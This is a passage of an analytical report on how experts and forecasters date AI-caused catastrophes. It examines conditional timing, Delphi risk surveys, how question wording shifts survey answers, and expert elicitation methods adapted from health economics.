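McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives a reason for a steep decline. He guesses that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built in 2022. He expects safety research to reduce that risk by about one percentage point a year, bringing it close to zero after 50 years. Applying this decline to the same arrival probabilities gives a median of about 2036. He acknowledges that the rate is a rough guess. The risk could fall faster if more researchers work on safety, or more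 slowly if their work has diminishing returns.

The risk might even rise if AGI is delayed. McAleese mentions war and a surplus of computing hardware as possible causes. If later AGI were more dangerous, reversing the forecast would move the date later instead of earlier.

The Metaculus risks are less trustworthy than the calculation makes them look. Combined with the arrival probabilities in the table, they imply a 22% chance of an existential catastrophe, while other Metaculus forecasts imply about a 9% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity this century and a 2% chance of near-extinction. This might be partly because an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone, but different groups of people probably answered the questions too. AGI can first arrive in only one of the five periods, so nobody can test more than one of the risk forecasts for those periods.

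### The delay between AGI and harm

Bayes' rule gives the date AGI arrives in futures that end in catastrophe. This is also the date of the catastrophe only if the harm immediately follows AGI's arrival.

McAleese uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as that of an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. A step risk spikes during or just after a single event. McAleese treats superintelligence as a step risk because, soon after it appears, either the catastrophe will have happened or a safe superintelligence will exist that can prevent later ones.

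Even on that view there is a delay, because AGI has to develop into superintelligence first. In a 2014 survey that McAleese cites, experts gave a 10% chance that this would take less than two years and a 75% chance that it would take less than thirty. Spreading the probability evenly between those points puts the median at about 19 years. Metaculus forecasters expected 28.7 months, though from a weaker kind of AGI. Added to the forecaster's 2047, the survey's delay gives a catastrophe in about 2066 and the Metaculus delay gives one in about 2049. The date depends more on which delay is used than on whether the risks come from the forecaster or Metaculus.

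If AGI is a state risk, the delay may be even longer. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume AGI by 2070 and give the probability of human extinction. The superforecasters' median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so two thirds of their extinction risk before 2200 falls after 2100, at least thirty years after AGI. The experts gave 6% and 7%, which puts most of the risk before 2100. According to Hadshar, this later survey did not further specify what would count as extinction, and its wording did not mention AI as the cause, so some of the superforecasters' extra risk in the 22nd century may come from other dangers.

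If a catastrophe typically follows AGI by 19 years and the question closes in 2100, most catastrophes from AGI that arrives after 2081 will happen too late to count. A forecaster who adds 19 years to every arrival date and ignores the deadline will therefore get a conditional date that is too late.

### Five-year risks from a Delphi study

A single probability for a short period doesn't show when in that period the event would happen, but it does give an average hazard rate. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide 24 such probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts with the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

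Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. Assuming organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm.

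If *p* is the probability over five years, the constant hazard rate is −ln(1 − *p*)/5. The next table applies this formula to the five risks with the highest average severity, then extends the calculation to the end of 2050, assuming the rate stays the same.

| Risk | By September 2030 | In any one year | By the end of 2050 | Conditional median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 4.7% | 71% | 2034 |
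| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 4.6% | 70% | 2034 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 3.9% | 63% | 2035 |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 3.6% | 60% | 2035 |
| False information | 12.8% | 2.7% | 50% | 2036 |

The chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 21.5%, the probability of the most likely single risk. The separate probabilities can't simply be added up to get the total. If all 24 risks were independent, the total would be over 90%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against that reading because they did not ask for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

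### Can both expert groups be right?

The expert panel's harm event requires only 50 deaths or the same $100 billion in damage. A disaster that kills a million people would qualify, so the panel's probability should be higher than the Delphi experts'. Yet if the risk is steady up to 2031, the panel's median answers imply only about a 12% chance of a harm event by September 2030, while the Delphi experts gave at least 21.5% to an event that sounds far worse.

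Much of the answer may lie in what each group counts as catastrophic. MIT's summary of the Delphi study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists ten areas of harm, including privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, while the panel's question covers only deaths and damage. The Delphi experts could also count losses that build up gradually, whereas the panel forecast a single event. One Delphi participant thought that losses from discriminatory AI decisions would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster.

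The two forecasts can agree only if at least two fifths of the 21.5% comes from harms that the panel's question excludes. The share would have to be even higher than that, because part of the panel's 12% is for accidents that kill dozens or hundreds of people.

Press coverage has lost this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by giving one-in-five odds that, within five years, AI will either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm that might kill millions. The article later gives the full definition, which includes financial losses and political damage, but a reader who stops at the first sentence will think the forecast is about mass death.

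The Delphi figures are also averages, while the panel's are medians. If 80 of 100 experts answer 10% and the other 20 answer 67%, the average is 21.4% but the median is 10%. The 21.5% is for a scenario in which nobody takes new measures against AI risks, whereas the panel's forecast includes whatever measures panellists expect. The figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12% when Saeri and colleagues asked about a scenario with practical, cost-effective measures. That is almost exactly the panel's probability for the much smaller harm.

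The answer format may have raised the figures as well. An expert with no opinion who divides 100 points evenly among five levels gives 20% to catastrophe. The scale also had a gap between "severe" losses, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which began at $100 billion, so an expert who expected losses of $50 billion had to choose between them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap and note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

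The two sets of forecasts can therefore be reconciled only by treating them as forecasts of different things. The Delphi study gives little reason to raise the panel's 62% or to move its date. The table's medians of 2034 to 2036 result from assuming constant risk, so their closeness to the panel's 2035 does not support that date. Any yearly chance between about 2% and 5%, continued to 2050, gives a median in those years for any type of harm.

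## Experiments on how the question is worded

Two groups may give different dates because the people differ, the definitions of the event differ, or the questions are worded differently. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers randomly assign people in one sample to different versions of a question. Any difference between their answers that is too large to be chance must then come from the wording.

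### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts, a research group, built a question-wording experiment into its surveys of machine-learning researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents. A random half received fixed-year questions about when AI would reach various milestones. The other half received fixed-probability questions, which give a probability and ask how many years it will take for a milestone to become that likely.

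The main milestone was AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the fixed-probability form, respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the milestone. In the fixed-year form, they gave the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

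In 2023, the average curve reached 50% after 17 years for people who named years, and after 34 years for people who named probabilities for fixed years. Combining both groups gave 24 years, or 2047. The fixed-year form also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The 17-year gap between the forms is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so anyone comparing surveys that use different forms could easily mistake the effect of wording for a change in opinion.

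The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the curves don't cause it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that people who named years put a 50% chance at a median of 20 years. People who named probabilities gave a median of only 30% for 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. The two question forms also produced different answers about when AI could replace retail salespeople. The median answer to the fixed-year question was a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of people asked to name the year for a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier.

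The curves do matter for individual forecasts. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski found that the worst fits miss the 10% or the 90% answer, never the 50% answer. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. A more flexible curve hardly changes the group's result, but a person's conditional date depends on the probability at the end of the window, where the fit may be poor. Every gamma curve also climbs to 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that the milestone may never happen.

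Neither form has proved more accurate for AI milestones. In an earlier preprint of their paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write that they don't know which to prefer, and they give the two equal weight. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities other than AI milestones in both forms, in randomly assigned sequences. According to *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, the fixed-probability answers gave a more consistent measure of each person's skill, but participants made more errors in that form and more often seemed not to understand it. Even a form that ranks forecasters well can push all their dates in the same direction.

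The 2023 round seems to be the latest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, uses that round's figure of 2047 for researchers' views and warns that other framings give substantially different results. The forecasts are now three years old, and AI has advanced quickly since, but the comparison between random halves of one sample doesn't depend on whether 2047 was a good forecast.

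### A survey that found no difference

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both forms to ask when an AI system will first have experiences of its own, such as pain. They surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024, giving each person one form. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference in median dates between the forms (p = .882, so a gap at least this large would be common by chance).

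The raw answers suggest that researchers asked to name years for fixed probabilities gave a lower chance in the near term, and a higher one by the end of the century, than those asked to name probabilities for fixed years. Those who named probabilities gave 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Those who named years put 10% at 2030, 50% at 2050 and 90% at 2100, which works out at about 18% by 2034.

Dreksler and colleagues point out that people answering the fixed-probability questions could not choose "never", which may have made their dates too early. In a separate question, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience, and the average was 29%. Someone who gives "never" a 29% chance has no year by which the event is 90% likely, but respondents had to name one. Asking first whether the event will ever happen, and then when it would happen if it does,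 avoids this problem.

### All tasks and all occupations

The 2023 AI Impacts survey found a much larger gap between forecasts for two descriptions of what seems to be nearly the same achievement. It asked 1,714 randomly chosen respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and another 774 when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

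An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecasts differ so much. If the two descriptions refer to the same event, the wording causes the whole gap.

The version about tasks was also the only one that told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the version about occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that seems hard to automate may have led them to give a later final date. The preprint adds that some people may have pictured physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only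 about when adoption would be feasible.

A survey about AI harm could have the same problem. Panellists who first list the safeguards an attacker would have to defeat may give a later date than panellists who first list recent accidents. The experiment can't show how large that effect would be, because the order of the questions changed along with the description.

Adamczewski suggests combining the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives an even chance by 2073. He also found that the media and other writers had reported the tasks result, 2047, far more widely than the later occupations result.

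### The effect on a conditional date

None of these surveys included a question about a conditional date, but one can be estimated from the answers. If the window for the tasks question closes 40 years after the survey, the occurrence probability in the fixed-year form is 50%. The conditional median is the time by which the probability reaches half of that, or 25%. The researchers' median answers were 10% within 10 years and 30% within 20, so linear interpolation gives a conditional median of about 17.5 years. The next table gives the results of the same calculation for the other questions.

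| Milestone and window | Form | Occurrence probability | Conditional median (years from the survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 40 years | Fixed-year | 50% | 18 |
| All tasks, 40 years | Fixed-probability | 77% | 16 |
| All occupations, 50 years | Fixed-year | 10% | 31 |
| All occupations, 50 years | Fixed-probability | 23% | 41 |
| AI with subjective experience, to 2100 | Fixed-year | 70% | 25 |
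| AI with subjective experience, to 2100 | Fixed-probability | 90% | 24 |

For tasks, changing the form of the question moves the unconditional median by 20 years in the raw answers but the conditional median by only two. Most of the effect is on the probability of occurrence. For occupations, people who named years expected full automation sooner overall, but their conditional date was ten years later because they put little of the early probability before year 40.

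The gap between tasks and occupations shrinks in the same way, from 69 years in the published forecasts to about nine. With a 40-year window and the fixed-year form, the conditional medians are about 18 years for tasks and 26 for occupations. The probability of occurrence falls from 50% for tasks to 7% for occupations.

The conditional date is stable partly because it has to fall inside the window, so no wording can move it by 69 years when the window is 40 years long. A date that changes little with the wording may also reflect little of what the forecasters know.

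Asking for the conditional date directly could produce a larger effect. The 2026 expert panel's harm question combined the two forms. Panellists gave a probability for a fixed year, 2050, and then, if they followed the panel's usual format, gave the years for fixed probabilities. If the pattern from the AI Impacts surveys carries over, the probability for 2050 is lower than a fixed-probability question would have implied, and the conditional date is earlier than a fixed-year question would have implied. These errors would partly cancel in the estimate of a 31% chance by 2035, but not in the date itself. Doubling the waiting time would move the panel's conditional median from 2035 to about 2045. That is probably an upper limit, since it would put half of the distribution in the last five years before 2050.

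Metaculus forecasters, who drew a curve over dates, put a catastrophe in 2036, while the panel's fixed-year answers imply 2050. The direction of this gap is consistent with the AI Impacts result. But different people answered the two questions, and they weren't randomly assigned, so the question format could account for all of the gap or very little of it.

### Percentages and odds

Wording can change the probability people give a rare event far more than it changed any of these dates. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about human extinction. Their median forecasts were a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance from AI.

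The institute then surveyed people in the same sample again and gave them examples of known probabilities. A coin has a 1 in 2 chance of landing tails, a person has a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. This time respondents had to complete the phrase "1 in X". Their median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

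| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both sets of answers are hard to take literally. Someone who really believed AI-caused extinction had a 2% chance would consider it thousands of times more likely than death by lightning, while someone who believed the chance was 1 in 30 million would consider it a hundred times less likely. Few people could have changed their view of AI that much between two surveys. They more likely meant "very unlikely" both times and took the number from the scale they were shown.

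In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up test that supports this reading. When the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger says this could mean that they are badly calibrated, or that they were trying to say the risk is very low. Answers given as percentages can instead be misleadingly high. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

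The examples may improve a forecast. During the interview, Karger asked the host for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. The host first guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The correct figure is about 1 in 50,000. Death statistics make it possible to check such an answer, but nobody can check whether the examples moved the forecasts of extinction closer to the truth.

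The comparison has two weaknesses. The institute asked the same people twice instead of assigning them to formats at random, so their first answer may have affected their second. It also changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the effect could come from either. At the time of the interview, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. Both groups may be harder to sway, since many of the experts already had an opinion about the risk and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities.

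There is some evidence that wording affects specialists' answers too, though less. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers several versions of a question about outcomes as bad as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

In a two-part forecast, the probability that the event happens may be far more sensitive to wording than the date is. Suppose someone expects a constant risk of AI-caused extinction over the 75 years to 2100. If they lower the total risk from 2% to 1 in 30 million, the chance of extinction by any given year falls by a factor of about 600,000, but the median date, assuming extinction happens by 2100, moves later by only about ten weeks. A planner could therefore receive a reasonable date along with a probability that is wrong by several orders of magnitude.

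The answer format probably matters much less for the panel's 62% chance of a major harm event. People routinely use percentages for events that are about as likely as not, and writing 62% as "1 in 1.6" doesn't give them a new range of tiny numbers to choose from. The format is more likely to affect the panel's forecasts of 1% to 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050. Testing the odds format on a random half of the panel would be more informative for those forecasts than reporting another decimal place.

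### A share of votes reported as a probability

A dispute in late 2025 was about a different kind of error, in which survey organisers asked for one quantity and reported another. The first survey of the expert panel, LEAP, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents forecast what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

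Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, challenged the question and the report in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*. One objection is that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote doesn't have a 55% chance of winning, because the chance also depends on how uncertain the forecast is. Bouchard also gives the example of a survey that asks what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland has erupted again. The true answer will be close to either 0% or 100%, whatever the chance of an eruption is today.

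A respondent who reports the share they expect on average is combining three separate beliefs:

expected share = *P* × share if progress is rapid + (1 − *P*) × share if it is not

Here *P* is the respondent's probability of rapid progress. The expected share equals *P* only if the respondent thinks that everyone on the panel will judge correctly in 2030. Suppose a respondent expects 80% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress has been rapid, and 15% to choose it even if progress has been slower. An answer of 23% then corresponds to a *P* of only 12%. A respondent with the same beliefs who reports the most likely share, rather than the expected share, could answer 15%.

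Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one includes AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots that can load a dishwasher. Calling this "slow" may lead respondents to treat it as the minimum, and there was no option for less progress. A co-author of the LEAP report, replying in a personal capacity, argued that "best matching" covers progress slower than the slow scenario and that the panellists can understand this. The co-author added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. Responses to a single version of the question can't show who is right, because measuring an anchoring effect requires a second group with different scenarios.

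The co-author defended asking experts to forecast the panel's opinion, because the institute can then reward accuracy. In 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count the panel's votes. The co-author accepted that the report should have included the words "best matching". By December 2, 2025, the institute had also corrected the larger error, and the report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

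The answers are still useful as forecasts of the panel's opinion, and the institute will be able to score them. If it repeats the question and the expected share rises from 23% to 40%, the cause could be a change in the respondents' view of AI or in their view of one another. But the answers don't provide a probability of rapid progress that could be used to calculate, for example, the overall chance of a catastrophe across the three scenarios.

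The panel's AGI forecast also relies on panellists' future judgement, but it doesn't have this flaw. Agreement among most of the panel is a yes-or-no event, so the 80% is a probability. The harm question doesn't involve a vote.

### Splitting an event into pathways

Breaking the event into parts can also change the occurrence probability that survey respondents give. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) investigate a finding that people judge an outcome less likely once they learn the probability of every route to it. The original explanation was that the low figures for single routes make people think the outcome is unlikely. Ingendahl and colleagues suspected instead that people misread or mishandle the numbers. They reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of participants who gave extremely low answers produced much of the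 effect.

A survey on AI harm could easily create these conditions. If ten independent routes to a disaster each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one leads to a disaster is 40%, but a respondent who sees only the separate 5% figures may give a much lower answer. The same could happen with a list of years. A 4% chance each year gives a chance of more than 60% by the end of 2050, even though every figure on the list is small. If only a minority of respondents make this mistake, as the reanalysis suggests, it would affect a median less than an average.

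This effect is on the probability people give an outcome, and it isn't clear how it would change a conditional date. The date would stay the same if a respondent lowered the probability of every route by the same proportion, but it would be earlier if they dismissed only the slow, complicated routes.

### "If it happens, when?" and "by when?"

None of these experiments tested how people date an AI harm on the assumption that it happens. They compared unconditional questions with each other or tested probabilities without dates. The students in the late-bus problem did have to combine whether an event would happen with when, and most did so badly, but they started from probabilities they were given instead of judging their own.

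People may answer the two questions differently. Those who assume a disaster happens may give an early date because they picture one involving technology close to today's, as the previous section suggested. Others may ignore the condition and give the date by which they think the event is likely overall, which would usually be later. These tendencies would shift the answers in opposite directions, so it is unclear which question would produce earlier dates.

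An expert panel could test this by randomly dividing its members into three groups. The first would answer the present two-part question. The second would give the plain probability of a harm event by 2031, 2035 and 2050. The third would assume that the event happens by the end of 2050 and give the probability that it happens by 2031 and by 2035. Comparing the first and third groups, which both assume the event happens, would isolate the effect of naming years instead of probabilities. The second group's answers would show whether people asked directly give the same probability as multiplying the two parts, which is how readers must get the figure of 31% by 2035.

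LEAP's 339 experts, split into three groups of 113, would be enough to detect a large effect. If their answers varied as much as those of Dreksler's researchers did about 2034, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference between two groups' averages. Detecting smaller effects would require the 1,400 members of the public, who may respond to wording differently from experts. The LEAP co-author who replied to Bouchard said the institute was already testing framing within the panel and would publish more about the results.

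## Methods for interviewing experts about when

An interviewer can read back an expert's answer, ask what the expert assumed and let them change it. Health economists do this regularly. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) often has to judge a new cancer drug when the trial has followed patients for only a year or two, so it needs estimates of how many will still be alive after ten years. *Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025), written for NICE, explains how to get such estimates from doctors. The share of patients still alive at a given time corresponds to the probability that a disaster has not happened by then. Most of the procedures below come from interviews about proportions or amounts and need small changes to work for a date.

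### Halving the range

In the quartile method, the expert first names the earliest and latest dates they consider plausible. They then choose a median that splits this range into two equally likely parts, and split each part the same way to get the other two quartiles. As a check, the interviewer offers an imaginary prize for picking which of the four periods will contain the event. An expert who clearly prefers one period needs to adjust the quartiles. For a conditional date, the expert assumes at every step that the event happens within the window.

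The main advantage is that the interviewer never suggests a year. Czech National Bank slides (2024) describe a similar procedure for inflation forecasts, in which people choose their own minimum and maximum so that researchers don't impose a starting point. Oakley and colleagues advise against recruiting experts who have already seen a statistical model's projections, unless too few others are available. An AI expert who has read that the 2026 panel chose 2035 may likewise find that year hard to forget.

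When experts are asked for a median date, their most likely mistake is to halve the years instead of the probability. For a window from the start of 2027 to the end of 2050, this gives a median at the end of 2038, whatever they believe about the risk. Oakley and colleagues discourage evenly spaced quartiles by telling experts that the first quartile should usually be closer to the median than to the lower limit. That is poor advice for a date in a closed window. If an expert expects constant risk and gives the event a 60% chance of happening in this window, the quartiles come 4.3, 9.3 and 15.7 years after the start, so the first is closer to the start than to the median.

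An analyst can turn the answers into a curve by joining the points with straight lines. The alternative is to choose a family of smooth curves and find the member that minimises

*R* = sum of (*pᵢ* − *F*(*xᵢ*))²

Here *pᵢ* is the expert's probability that the event happens by date *xᵢ*, and *F*(*xᵢ*) is the probability given by the fitted curve. The interviewer then tells the expert the dates by which the curve reaches other probabilities, such as 1%, 10%, 90% and 99%, and refits the curve if the expert disagrees. If the forecast assumes that the event happens by 2050, the curve must also reach 100% by then.

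### Chips and a "never" box

In the chip method, also called the roulette method, an expert builds a bar chart by distributing chips among ranges of values. For *Dietary reference values for sodium*, the European Food Safety Authority gave each expert 20 chips, each representing a 5% probability. The experts first made individual charts and then agreed on one as a group.

For an AI disaster, the boxes would be periods of years, with one more for "not by the end of 2050". An expert might place the chips like this:

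| Box | Chips | Probability | Share of the conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 2031–2035 | 4 | 20% | 33% |
| 2036–2040 | 3 | 15% | 25% |
| 2041–2050 | 3 | 15% | 25% |
| Not by the end of 2050 | 8 | 40% | – |

The chart covers both whether and when the event would happen, and the expert can see that a chip added to one period has to come from another period or from the "never" box. In surveys without such a box, some people have to improvise a way to say "never". *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) asked AI researchers how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of automating various shares of human work. Of the 164 who finished, 15 gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years. The paper took these answers to mean "never" and left them out of the fitted curves, so the published dates exclude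 the people most doubtful that the milestone would ever come.

The choice of boxes can affect the answer. An expert with no firm view who puts four chips in each of the five boxes has given the disaster an 80% chance without meaning to. Chips worth 5% are also too coarse for rare events, since an expert who thinks the risk is 1% must choose between 0% and 5%. Oakley and colleagues warn that if the boxes are badly chosen, an expert may put all the chips in one, which gives no information about the shape of the curve. They prefer to ask for quartiles first and use the answers to choose sensible ranges for later questions.

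### The chance in each year

An interviewer can also ask for the hazard rate directly: "Suppose there has been no such disaster by the start of 2031. What is the chance of one during 2031?" Multiplying the chances of getting through each year gives the probability of no disaster by any date. If an expert answers 2% for each year up to 2030, 4% for each year in the 2030s and 6% for each year in the 2040s, the calculation for the whole window, counting 2031–2040 and 2041–2050 as the two decades, is

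0.98⁴ × 0.96¹⁰ × 0.94¹⁰ = 0.33

The occurrence probability is therefore 67%, and the conditional median falls around the start of 2039.

Asking about the hazard rate suits experts who have a theory about what will make AI more or less dangerous. Oakley and colleagues recommend discussing it in every survival interview, though without asking for numbers. The doctors list everything that might raise the risk of death after the trial, then everything that might lower it, and then say which effect they expect to be stronger. An AI expert could similarly list wider use and more capable systems as reasons the risk might rise, and better safeguards as a reason it might fall.

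Small errors in the yearly answers add up over a long window. Raising every answer from 3% to 4% increases the probability of an event within 24 years from 52% to 62%, but moves the conditional median only eight months earlier. Experts may also forget to assume that no event happened in earlier years, and instead give the unconditional probability for each year. Asking about 24 separate years is also tiring. *Bayes linear kinematics in a dynamic Bayesian survival model* (2014), a statistical study of patients' survival, uses intervals that grow longer over time and takes a constant hazard as the starting point for its assumptions.

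Asking about many dates may not reveal much more than asking about one. Oakley and colleagues suspect that once experts have estimated survival at five years, they may choose the ten-year figure mainly to make the curve look smooth. Their guidance therefore includes only one time point by default, along with the discussion of risk. An interviewer can still learn something from a conditional follow-up. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* (Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues, 2025) reviews an exercise in which experts estimated survival at 20 years twice, once assuming that 40% of patients had survived to ten years and once assuming 70%. For AI, an interviewer could ask what chance the expert would give a disaster by 2050 if none had happened by 2035.

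### Whether first, then when

The 2026 panel's two-part format has a precedent in the planning of clinical trials, where a drug may take months to work or may never work. In *Assurance Methods for designing a clinical trial with a delayed treatment effect* (2023), statisticians ask experts to suppose that the new drug does eventually affect survival and then to judge the size of the effect, which even an expert who doubts the drug can do.

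The calculation is the simplest of the four, since the analyst only multiplies the conditional curve by the occurrence probability. But the expert never sees the product, and may not notice that their two answers together imply something they don't believe. They may also forget the condition, as the previous section suggested.

Analysts can avoid asking whether the event will ever happen by fitting a cure model, in which some patients never have the event and their share is estimated from the data. *survextrap* (2023), which describes a software package for survival curves, compares this with adding a direct judgement about how many patients will be alive after 40 years. The direct judgement allows a wider range of curve shapes, because the long-term result doesn't depend on extending an equation fitted to the first 25 years. AI forecasting has no such data, so a curve drawn through an expert's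 early dates would be an even weaker basis for estimating the chance that a disaster never happens.

### Which format works best?

Few studies have compared formats, and none of those described here tested them on dates. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016) asked cancer specialists what proportion of patients with a rare complication would become paralysed. Each specialist answered with chips and with a hybrid method, in random order. In the hybrid method, the expert names the lowest, highest and most likely values, a formula divides the range into four intervals, and the expert gives a probability for each interval.

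The team invited 27 specialists and interviewed seven, of whom six completed both formats. Those six rated chips easier to use (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3.5 for the hybrid) but said the hybrid's results matched their beliefs better (4.5 against 4). Five of the seven would choose the hybrid next time, and one said that it "might be more accurate" because it required more thought. The estimated cost of each additional year of healthy life from the drug ranged from £162,600 to £175,500 depending on the format and how the team weighted the experts, a difference too small to change the conclusion.

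With six people, those scores could easily be due to chance. The paper also says that 5 on its ease scale means "extremely difficult", which would reverse the first result. A later study, *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA Applied on Artificial Thymus*, found chips harder to use than four fixed intervals, though apparently more precise. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* makes the strongest claim for chips, citing several experiments in which the format seemed to improve accuracy and reduce overconfidence. But *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, based on reviews and controlled experiments, found little evidence for almost any choice of method. An interviewer with time for two formats could use both and ask the expert to explain any difference between the answers.

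### Several experts

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, combines private answers with a group discussion. The organisers circulate a summary of the evidence and train the experts, and each expert then gives limits and quartiles without conferring. A facilitator displays the answers side by side and concentrates on serious disagreements, such as when one expert rules out any date after 2040 and another puts at least a quarter of the probability there. Finally, the group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The experts don't have to agree themselves, and unresolved disagreement should make the observer's probability distribution wider.

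Oakley and colleagues allow two hours for training, 15 minutes for each private estimate and about an hour to discuss the first quantity. In the 2026 panel's early surveys, the median expert spent about eight minutes on each question, with no discussion.

In the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method, experts also answer test questions to which the organisers know the answers. Those whose probability ranges are both accurate and narrow get more weight in the final average. This rewards demonstrated skill instead of seniority or confidence, but the weights can be extreme. Grigore and colleagues cite a medical study in which only two of 18 experts would have received any weight. Good test questions are also hard to find for AI disasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. Someone who can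 predict next year's benchmark scores may also have no special skill at predicting the date of a disaster in the 2040s.

The Delphi method, which RAND Corporation researchers invented in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with the anonymous rounds described earlier. Anonymity protects junior members from dominant colleagues, but written comments are often too brief for a proper argument. Oakley and colleagues recommend Delphi for survival estimates only if a facilitator interviews each expert individually. In a study as large as the 2025 Delphi survey of AI risks, which 214 people completed, interviewing everyone in all three rounds would take more than 600 conversations.

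### One interview about a harm event

Suppose that in January 2027 an interviewer asks an expert about the 2026 panel's harm event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The expert gives a 60% chance that it happens by the end of 2050 and, if it does, a median date of the end of 2035. The interviewer halves the 60% and reads back the result, a 30% chance that the event happens by the end of 2035 and a 30% chance that it happens in the fifteen years after.

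The expert says that 30% by 2035 is too high and that 20% would be closer. One of the original answers therefore has to change, and there are two simple ways to change it.

| | By the end of 2035 | 2036–2050 | Conditional median | Yearly chance before and after the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 30% | 30% | End of 2035 | 3.9%, then 3.7% |
| Keep the 60%, change the date | 20% | 40% | Late 2038 | 2.4%, then 4.5% |
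| Keep the date, change the 60% | 20% | 20% | End of 2035 | 2.4%, then 1.9% |

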